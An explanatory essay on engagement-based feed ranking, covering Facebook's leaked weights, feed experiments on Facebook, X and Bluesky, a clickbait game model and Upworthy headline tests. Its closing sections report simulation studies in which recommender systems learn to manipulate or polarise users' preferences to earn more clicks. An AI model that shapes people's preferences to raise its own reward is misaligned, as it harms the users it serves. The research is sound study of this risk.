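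The company's longest reply is Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from autumn 2021. It says that research on well-being heavily influenced the 2018 change and that Facebook kept refining the metric afterwards. The memo argues that political polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, and has fallen in some countries where many people use it. It adds that misinformation also circulates on messaging apps that have no ranking. It denies that Facebook profits from polarisation, and says that hate speech had fallen to about 0.05% of what people saw.

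Backstrom replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook employs teams to limit the damage. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, said the company was still working to identify content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so that it could show less of it.

Facebook is right that a change to one company's ranking can't explain decades of American polarisation. But its staff had mostly made the narrower claim that the score rewarded divisive posts, and the company partly concedes this in the memo. It wrote that everyone has a "rogue uncle" or old classmate with extreme views, and that the change made people more likely to see their posts. The figure for hate speech does little to rebut the staff's claim, because a post can start a bitter argument without containing hate speech.

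### How much depends on the leaks

Lever confirmed that the angry reaction had a weight of zero, but the other weights are known only from leaked documents, as are the 2018 surveys, the findings about angry reactions, the Polish party's estimate and the effects of the corrections. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues explain in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied more than 1,300 internal documents and gave them to Congress. Their outlet, Gizmodo, has published many of them, including the report on political parties. It withheld two parts of a series on the MSI metric that contained sensitive information, according to *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin.

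A former member of a Facebook integrity team worried that reporters were misreading the documents. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* agrees that the coverage, including its own, was naive about the role of posts on Workplace, the company's internal network. An employee's post may express one person's opinion or promote one team's project, which is a good reason to trust the tables of weights and the launch announcements more than the alarmed comments underneath them.

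A little evidence comes from outside Facebook. Nina Jankowicz, who studied social media in Central and Eastern Europe, told Hagey and Horwitz that many parties there had complained to her about the change. In 2019 the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing well on Facebook and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab cautioned that such content might have done well regardless of the ranking.

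### Facebook's ranking in 2025 and 2026

Facebook later made news and political posts less prominent. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines the effects of this policy, which critics called a "War on News". Demoting a whole subject avoids rewarding political arguments, but it also hides political reporting that readers would have found worth their time.

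In its 2026 announcement about typed requests, Meta still described a ranking system that infers people's interests from their behaviour. The weights in the leaked documents are more than five years old, so they are a poor guide to how much weight a comment carries today.

Meta has also removed one of the safeguards around the score, at least in the United States. In January 2025 it told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to sources and an internal document cited in Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. As a result, a hoax can now keep all the points it earns from comments.

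## Experiments that compare engagement ranking with other feeds

Most of what is known about the effects of Facebook's weights comes from inside the company. Outside researchers have tested feeds more directly by comparing the posts an engagement-based feed shows people with those another feed, usually a reverse-chronological one, would have shown them. Because the reverse-chronological feed is limited to accounts people follow, the comparison helps to separate the effect of the ranking from that of whom people chose to follow.

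### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and had each install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in the person's engagement-based feed. The extension covered the page while it worked, so nobody saw the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed and mixed the two sets in random order. For each tweet, they asked what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it.

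The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings ordinarily vary from tweet to tweet. The last column converts each difference into the chance that a random tweet from the engagement-based feed would score higher than a random tweet from the chronological one, with 50% meaning no difference. This conversion is only a rough guide because it assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.

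| Rating | Difference (SD) | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | 63% |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 | 70% |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | 58% |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | 53% |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 | 57% |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 | 45% |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | 52% |
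| Wish to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 | 45% |

The last two rows come closest to measuring quality. People liked the engagement-based feed only slightly better overall, and liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Its small overall advantage presumably came from non-political tweets. Some political tweets seem to resemble the bait in the invented catalogue, because they attract reactions from people who would rather not see more of them.

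Milli and colleagues had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and the significant results remained so after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4 judged the tone of the tweets. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). They also answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, whereas they would ordinarily scroll past most of them.

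The ranking also influences the chronological feed. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors may write angrier tweets because the ranking promotes them. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison may understate the ranking's effect.

### Ranking the same tweets by what people wanted

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a feed based on readers' stated preferences. A tweet got 1 point if the reader wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent, and −1 if not. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets out of each person's twenty or so, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's own selection, these tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and readers' feelings changed in the same way.

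The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while those attacking the other side were about as common as before. The new feed did not detectably improve readers' opinions of their opponents compared with the engagement-based feed.

Agan and colleagues found the reverse on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced the advantage of friends who shared the user's race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be a more deliberate choice than preferring one's own race or religion.

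The side effect may partly come from the small pool of tweets. Twitter could choose from far more than the twenty in the pool, and roughly half of those twenty were there because they were engaging, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. Many tweets were also bound to tie because there were only three possible scores, so the rule for breaking ties mattered. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side.

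### Comparing feeds with personal values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with what people say matters to them in life. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured how much each participant cared about 19 values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, from a standard theory in psychology. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, using only posts from accounts each participant followed.

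They summarised the match as a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the 19 values. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For all users together, the correlation between their own values and those the ranking favoured was −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.13). The table gives the figures by party.

| What the researchers compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
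|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the ranking favours | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly follow accounts that share their values, and like and repost posts that do too. But Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and that X then shows them more such posts. Because X's formula weighted replies far more heavily than likes, even rare replies could have a large influence on the feed.

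The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the study was observational, and the paper calls for an experiment to test the mechanism. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstated the findings in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because about 93% of the recorded engagements were likes and reposts, which tended to match people's values.

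The negative correlation also doesn't show that X works out what each person dislikes and serves more of it. The researchers seem to have estimated which values X favours across all users, not for each user. On average, X favoured posts about tradition, security and obeying rules over posts about caring and concern for others. The values of someone who ranks caring first and tradition last would correlate negatively with that pattern even if X treated all users alike.

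An earlier audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), found that Twitter showed far-left participants 22% more of the tweets by far-left accounts they followed than a neutral selection would have. The audit had only 51 far-left participants, and the confidence interval ran from 5% to 43%. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that the ranking mainly promotes posts people object to.

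Epstein and colleagues repeated their study and again found a gap between the parties. The correlation was −0.20 for Democrats but slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans. The difference between the parties is therefore better established than the claim that X's ranking goes against the values of both.

Agreement with a reader's values is also different from quality. A Democrat who cares little for tradition may still find an essay defending it worth reading. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, that ranking by values would change feeds a great deal. People wouldn't necessarily find those feeds more worthwhile, though. Epstein himself called the prospect of "value echo chambers" frightening.

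### Turning the ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

Audits like these compare posts at one moment. To find out how a feed affects people, researchers have to change it and observe users over time. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feeds to reverse-chronological ones.

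People in the chronological group spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Guess and colleagues report that political content and content from untrustworthy sources increased in their feeds on both platforms, while uncivil content decreased on Facebook.

The fall in time spent is hard to interpret because engagement ranking may have shown people posts they wanted or kept them online longer than they intended. The chronological feed showed content that was more civil but less reliable, and these changes could have had opposing effects on attitudes.

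Related experiments at Meta showed people fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and again attitudes did not change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, introducing an interview with Guess, concluded that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

There is reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because only the participants' feeds changed. Their friends, the newspapers they read and the politicians they followed were still writing for the old ranking. If the ranking polarises people by changing what authors post, as the Polish party's staff said it had, an experiment on readers would miss most of the effect. Milli and colleagues raise this objection, and it applies to every experiment of this kind, including those that find effects.

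The intervention may also have been too blunt, because replacing the whole ranking changes many things at once and makes the effect of any one of them hard to detect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues argue that if a particular kind of post polarises people, researchers should change how much of it people see.

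Some critics object to Meta's involvement. A company can also alter its ranking during an experiment without telling the researchers, although this could happen in independent studies too. Despite these objections, the result is good evidence that moving one person to a chronological feed for up to three months has little effect on that person's political attitudes, though it is much weaker evidence about how years of ranking have affected everyone.

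### Turning the ranking on at X

Most participants in the Meta experiment had already used a ranked feed for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by studying people who start using a ranked feed as well as people who stop. In summer 2023, X users could choose between an engagement-based feed, which about 76% of the participants were using, and a chronological feed, which the other 24% were using. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

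The table shows the effect of each switch, in standard deviations, measured against people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
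| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except partisanship and dislike of the other party, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. For example, people who switched it on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect from switching it off, since about three times as many people had started on the engagement-based feed as on the other feed.

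The reason may be that people keep following accounts they discovered through the ranking, even after it is turned off. Those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to chronological feeds at the end, those feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If Facebook's users behave similarly, the Meta experiment could have found no effect even if the ranking had influenced people's politics when they first started using it.

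This explanation of the earlier result is plausible but unproven. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may react differently to ranked posts. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. About 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed, though the researchers couldn't verify this for most of them. The effect on opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

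A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The median post had 933 likes in the engagement-based feed and 40 in the chronological feed, so the ranking strongly favoured popular posts. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the engagement-based feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0% respectively. The engagement-based feed also showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations.

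The political direction of these effects provides little evidence about engagement as a proxy. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that it may depend on which posts happened to be popular on X in 2023 or on what the platform's owner wanted. They cite earlier research which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Gauthier and colleagues also found that X gave a bigger boost to activists from the user's own side, among both Democrats and others. Like the audit by Bouchaud and colleagues, this is evidence against the simple ragebait story that X mostly shows people their opponents.

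### Three feeds on Bluesky

In the experiments on X and Meta's platforms, researchers had to use the companies' existing rankings. Bluesky, a social network with an open design, lets outsiders build their own rankings. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady (2026) ran an experiment on Bluesky, and the plan had gone through peer review at *Nature* before the experiment began. The results are in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*.

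Brady's team recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and randomly gave each person one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in reverse-chronological order. The researchers designed the third, "diversified extremity", to limit the influence of a few extreme users. It demoted people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The researchers told participants only that they might or might not notice a difference in their feed.

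Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used it thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts, which may make them slower to object to abuse.

The third feed reduced toxicity and outrage compared with the engagement-based feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Brady takes this as evidence against the common assumption that a less toxic feed must be less enjoyable.

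The engagement-based feed did not significantly increase how much people posted, liked or shared. A company's ranking usually does increase activity, as in the experiments at Meta and X, so the researchers' version was probably less effective at raising engagement than a commercial one. This makes the rise in outrage more striking, but it also means that the experiment can't show how much engagement a company would lose by adopting the third feed. Bluesky's users also lean left, and two months is a short time for habits to change.

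### Why beliefs change less than feeds

The audits found large differences in what feeds show, while most of the experiments found small effects on beliefs or none. These results can all be right, because a new ranking changes a person's feed the same day but affects their opinions only through the posts they read. Those posts compete with what they hear from family, see on television and read on other sites, so the large changes in what people saw on Facebook and X needn't have changed their politics much within a few months.

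The results also depend on which beliefs researchers measure. The seven-week experiment on X changed opinions on current issues but not affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions about the news are more malleable than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to shift.

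A narrower intervention can change affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues left X's ranking in place but moved posts expressing contempt for democracy or for the other party up or down the feed. After ten days with fewer such posts, people felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, the gap between Americans' feelings about the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

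*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment, which used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and the other participants each got one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of the two also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, political posts that both parties were likely to value, or posts that contradicted stereotypes about each party.

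Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth by about 1.5 degrees. The effect on the researchers' broader index of polarisation was only 0.03 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. The effects might be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and users had no reason to change what they posted. But they might be smaller if users learned to imitate the favoured kinds of post.

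Participants who saw the altered feeds also reported slightly fewer positive experiences on social media than the control group. So a feed that makes people less hostile isn't necessarily one they like better. Four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarisation, which is a public benefit, and none was designed to find the posts each person would consider most worthwhile.

A chronological feed doesn't select posts for quality either. An account that posts fifty times a day appears in it fifty times, even if the posts are dull. On X, the chronological feed contained more than twice as many posts from news organisations as the engagement-based feed (27% compared with 11%) and fewer from entertainment accounts (42% compared with 52%). Some readers would consider that an improvement, but others would find it boring. On Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed showed people more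 material from untrustworthy sources.

A chronological feed is therefore a weak baseline, and outperforming engagement ranking on a particular measure doesn't make it a good feed. It would be better to compare engagement ranking with the posts a person would have picked from everything available. Milli and colleagues came closest to this when they re-ranked tweets by stated preference, but they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, while Twitter had thousands. Nobody has asked Twitter's users which of those thousands they would have wanted to see.

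## How creators and viewers change in response to the ranking

Creators can gain by adapting when a platform changes its ranking for everyone, but they have little reason to adapt to an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people. What viewers want may change too, although most research on that consists of computer simulations.

### A game between creators

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators' adaptation as a game. Each creator makes one item and decides how much work to do that benefits readers, such as checking facts, and how much gaming to do, meaning tricks such as a sensational headline that make the item worse to read. Both increase engagement, but gaming does so with less effort.

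"Substance" is a clearer name for the first ingredient, which Immorlica and colleagues call "quality", because an item can have a lot of it and still not be worth reading if the gaming is bad enough. The reader's overall benefit depends on both ingredients, so it better reflects whether the item was worth their time.

In their simplest example, an item with substance s and gaming g has

engagement = s + g

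cost to the creator = s + γg

benefit to the reader = s − g/t + α

Here γ < 1 is the cost of a unit of gaming, t is the reader's tolerance for gaming, and α is the benefit of an item that took no effort. The platform shows the reader the item with the highest engagement, excluding items whose benefit is below zero because the reader would rather do something else than look at them. A creator earns 1 if their item is shown and bears its cost whether or not anyone sees it.

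Suppose two creators compete for identical readers, with t = 1 and α = 0.5. An item made with no effort gives the reader a benefit of 0.5. A rival can beat it by adding a little gaming, and the first creator can respond with a little more, until gaming (g) reaches 0.5 and the reader gets no benefit. Any more gaming would drive the reader away, so a creator who then adds a unit of gaming must also add a unit of substance (s). Every item beyond this point has g = s + 0.5, so the items with the most substance also have the most gaming.

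Creators stop trying to outdo each other when an item takes 1 unit of effort, because being shown is worth only 1. No single item is a safe choice, because a rival could always do slightly more. At equilibrium, where neither creator can gain by changing strategy alone, each picks at random from a range of items. An item that takes 0.6 units of effort wins 60% of the time, so creators only break even on average.

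The table applies the equilibrium formulas to this example. It gives averages for the item that the reader actually sees.

| Ranking | Cost of gaming (γ) | Substance | Gaming | Benefit to reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| By engagement | 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| By engagement | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Random | any | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
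| By substance | any | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.17 |

Under random recommendation, creators gain nothing from adding substance or from gaming, so they do neither, and the reader keeps the basic benefit of 0.5. Ranking by engagement leads creators to add more substance, but they use it to get away with more gaming, and the reader ends up with almost no benefit. Immorlica and colleagues proved that readers do worse under engagement ranking than under random recommendation whenever they are identical and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, both methods leave the reader with zero benefit.

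The table also contains an odd result, which Immorlica and colleagues proved for identical readers. As gaming takes more effort, the average substance of what people read falls, because creators still have to game and have less effort left for anything else. They conclude that platforms might improve content by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. But readers get five times as much substance at γ = 0 as at γ = 0.9 and are no better off, because the gaming rises too. Publishing the formula would therefore help mainly if the extra substance matters for some other reason, such as accuracy.

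### Readers who differ, and crowds of creators

Engagement ranking can beat random recommendation when readers differ in how much gaming they tolerate. If some readers are only a little more tolerant than others, creators who want to attract the less tolerant ones have to supply more substance. More tolerant readers who see these items also get the substance, and the gaming bothers them less. Immorlica and colleagues constructed cases with two kinds of reader where this gain is large enough for engagement ranking to win. They also constructed cases where it loses because the readers' tolerances are further apart. Creators then aim at one group or the other, so fewer tolerant readers benefit from the substance supplied to attract less tolerant ones.

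A more divided audience can also weaken creators' incentive to make an effort. If there are ten very different groups, a creator can realistically win only about a tenth of the readers and will put in little effort. For any number of groups N, there is a case in which the average substance people consume is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 if the platform ranked by substance. With enough groups, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by substance would. This can't happen when all readers are identical, so a platform can't assume that better content would bring at least as much engagement.

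More competition doesn't necessarily raise standards either. If 100 creators compete for identical readers, the equilibrium formula implies that about 95 of them spend less than 1% of what being shown is worth. The winning item costs 50% of that value on average, down from 67% with two creators. Most of the catalogue is therefore filler that hardly anyone sees. Software that generates text and video cheaply could add to this filler, but the model doesn't cover accounts that post thousands of items, because each creator in it makes only one.

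The prize in the game could be advertising income, a payment from the platform or just attention. A creator receives the same prize each time the platform shows their content, however much engagement follows. If a platform paid by the reply or by the minute watched, a creator would have a reason to add more gaming even after beating every rival.

The game's least realistic assumption is that readers know what an item is worth before they choose it. Much real clickbait works because they don't. The invented catalogue with ten bait items assumed instead that people click first and find out afterwards, and its worst items had the biggest advantage. Both assumptions can hold in the same feed. Regular viewers of a channel know roughly what is behind its lurid thumbnails and may put up with them for the videos, but they can still fall for a stranger's link.

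Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between substance and gaming in a version of Milli and colleagues' Twitter data with 1,730 participants. They used a tweet's likes as a proxy for substance and the author's anger, which readers had rated from 0 to 4, as a proxy for gaming. The rank correlation between likes and anger was 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. In the chronological feed, it was 0.14 for political tweets and practically zero for other tweets.

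These correlations are weak and provide little evidence about the game. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, and people like angry tweets they agree with, so anger and likes would rise together even if authors put no extra work into the angry tweets.

### What headline tests reward

Publishers' own experiments show more directly the incentives that authors face. Upworthy, founded in 2012, was one of the most successful pioneers of clickbait. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site then tested the most promising ones on randomly chosen visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. They had registered their hypotheses and methods before receiving the data.

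Because each test compared headlines for the same story, the differences in clicks came from the wording. In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Visitors clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%.

No editor could have noticed this effect in a single test. An average headline got about 3,800 displays and 52 clicks, and chance alone would often change the number of clicks by seven, or 14%. But an editor who keeps the winner of every test could drift towards negative wording over thousands of tests without intending to, much as a company's feed drifts towards whatever raises its test metrics. Any such drift at Upworthy had not gone far, since positive words were still slightly more common in the headlines than negative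 ones, at 2.83% of all words compared with 2.62%.

Other features of a headline made far more difference. For one story, 0.92% of visitors clicked on a headline that told readers to imagine being raped at work and having a boss who deliberately tries to silence them. Only 0.21% clicked on another that asked people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes.

Upworthy's stories got fewer clicks as the site aged. An increase of one standard deviation in the site's age lowered the odds of a click by about 27%, whereas the same increase in the share of negative words raised them by only 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues infer that the site's headlines worked best while the style was new to people, which would mean that readers adapt to authors as well as authors to readers. A changing audience might also explain part of the decline.

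These tests measured clicks, not whether readers regretted clicking. A negative headline can also be the accurate one, as it presumably was for the story about rape. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which also uses field experiments on headlines, describes earlier work as supporting conflicting views about which emotions appeal to people most.

Sharing could strengthen the incentive. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points out that if people post links to negative articles more often, journalists have a reason to write more of them. People who post for fun can see which of their posts got the most likes, so they face a similar incentive without running any tests. These incentives don't prove that anyone responded to them, and the clearest accounts of authors changing what they wrote are still those that political parties gave Facebook after its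 2018 change.

### Making users easier to predict

A system's click predictions can become more accurate because the model improves or because its recommendations change users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. In a feed, this could be a change in users' interests or in who keeps using it. For example, a feed full of inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and keep those whose clicks are easier to predict.

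Changing people's behaviour isn't always bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make drivers brake. Problems arise when a system can score better by changing people in ways its designers never intended.

Whether a system exploits this possibility depends on how its designers train it. If they reward it only for the next click, later effects don't add to its reward. Krueger and colleagues showed that changing the training method can change whether the system exploits the possibility, even if the goal stays the same. They simulated a news recommender in which users always become more interested in articles similar to those they see, and visit less often if the top article doesn't match their interests.

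One experiment compared recommenders trained in the ordinary way with others trained by population-based training, which runs several copies in parallel (here 20) and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those from population-based training caused more drift above 60% accuracy and less below it. A single type of user typically dominated after a few hundred steps.

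A company does something similar when it compares two rankings for several weeks and keeps the one with better retention. If that ranking did better partly because it changed its users, the company will adopt it without anyone having planned the change. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from changes it had caused. That worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

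### A simulation, step by step

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. They define a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if it has learned to make at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

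In their simulation, the system makes 30 recommendations to one user and earns a point for each click. Every time, it can choose an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five simulated users:

| User | Chance of clicking a left-wing article | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
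| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The system has no information about which user it is serving except that user's clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans added one rule for how people change, which is that when a partisan user sees an article from the other side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. They based this loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

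An example with one invented number shows why the rule matters. The strong-left user has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Suppose each right-wing article shown raises the chance of a click on a left-wing one by 5 percentage points. If the system shows 30 left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, it can expect only 0.7 clicks from them, but the chance of a click on each of the 23 left-wing articles that follow rises to 75%. Those bring in about 17.3 clicks, for a total of about 18. A system that looked only one step ahead would never show the first right-wing article, because a left-wing one is more likely to get an immediate click.

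The trained system learned a strategy of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what sort of user it was serving. During the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles to users who were now more partisan. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not use this polarising strategy on the centrist user, who mostly got centrist articles. The same three phases appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the system on partisan users who were not included in its training.

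The person clicking changes, but the system still counts their clicks accurately. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this is why most proposed remedies for systems that corrupt their own reward don't carry over to feeds. One remedy that might carry over is to reward the system for the clicks it would have got from the user's original preferences. But a user who became interested in politics independently of the feed would then keep getting too little of it.

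The polarising strategy was unnecessary, because a simpler one earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then only articles from the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training still kept producing the polarising strategy. The similar rewards are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that a company might lose few clicks by ruling such strategies out. But even the simpler strategy would polarise people somewhat, since about a third of its random recommendations to a partisan user come from the other side.

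### Judging a change in taste

In the last simulation, the system seems clearly to harm its users. Other changes in taste are harder to judge, because people often come to like things they once found dull and are glad they did. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by measuring the same recommendations against several sets of preferences.

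Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences can point in any direction on a circle, and who value an item more the more closely its direction matches their own. The users gradually adopt preferences that are convenient given what they expect the system to show them. Users in one part of the circle choose more consistently, so a system can get more engagement by moving people there. The researchers compared a system that looks one step ahead with one that plans over many steps, then added a penalty for unwanted shifts in preferences to the second.

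| Preferences used to value the items | One step ahead | Many steps ahead | Many steps, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. The system that looked one step ahead also moved users' preferences towards the same region, though less strongly, so short-sighted training isn't a complete safeguard.

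Users' original preferences are a crude standard, because a feed that met it perfectly would never introduce anyone to a new interest. The last row of the table allows for some change by comparing users' preferences with those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from this baseline as a reason to investigate, but they don't claim that people ought to develop this way.

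The penalty made the planning system do much better by both these standards. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though few companies would agree.

These results show a problem with judging items by what people would think on reflection, because people whose tastes have changed will reflect with their new tastes. Users of the planning system could sincerely report in a satisfaction survey that they were getting what they wanted, and the system would appear to be a success.

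### How much happens outside simulations

All the results on distributional shift, preference shift and user tampering described so far come from simulations with no human participants. In each one, the researchers wrote the rule by which recommendations change people, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the system. The simulations show that a system can learn to exploit such a rule, but not how common this is in practice.

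Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate preferences in practice. Companies do use the training methods: Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and Kasirzadeh and Evans cite its use at Facebook. But a real system chooses among far more than three sources, and its users also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Learning that an unpopular recommendation today will increase reward several months later would be much harder than learning it within a session of 30.

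Two experiments provide evidence that using a feed changes what people do later. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people paid to use social media less still used it less after the payments stopped. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched on X's ranking began to follow different accounts. Neither result establishes the stronger claim that a ranking selected posts because of their effect on later behaviour.

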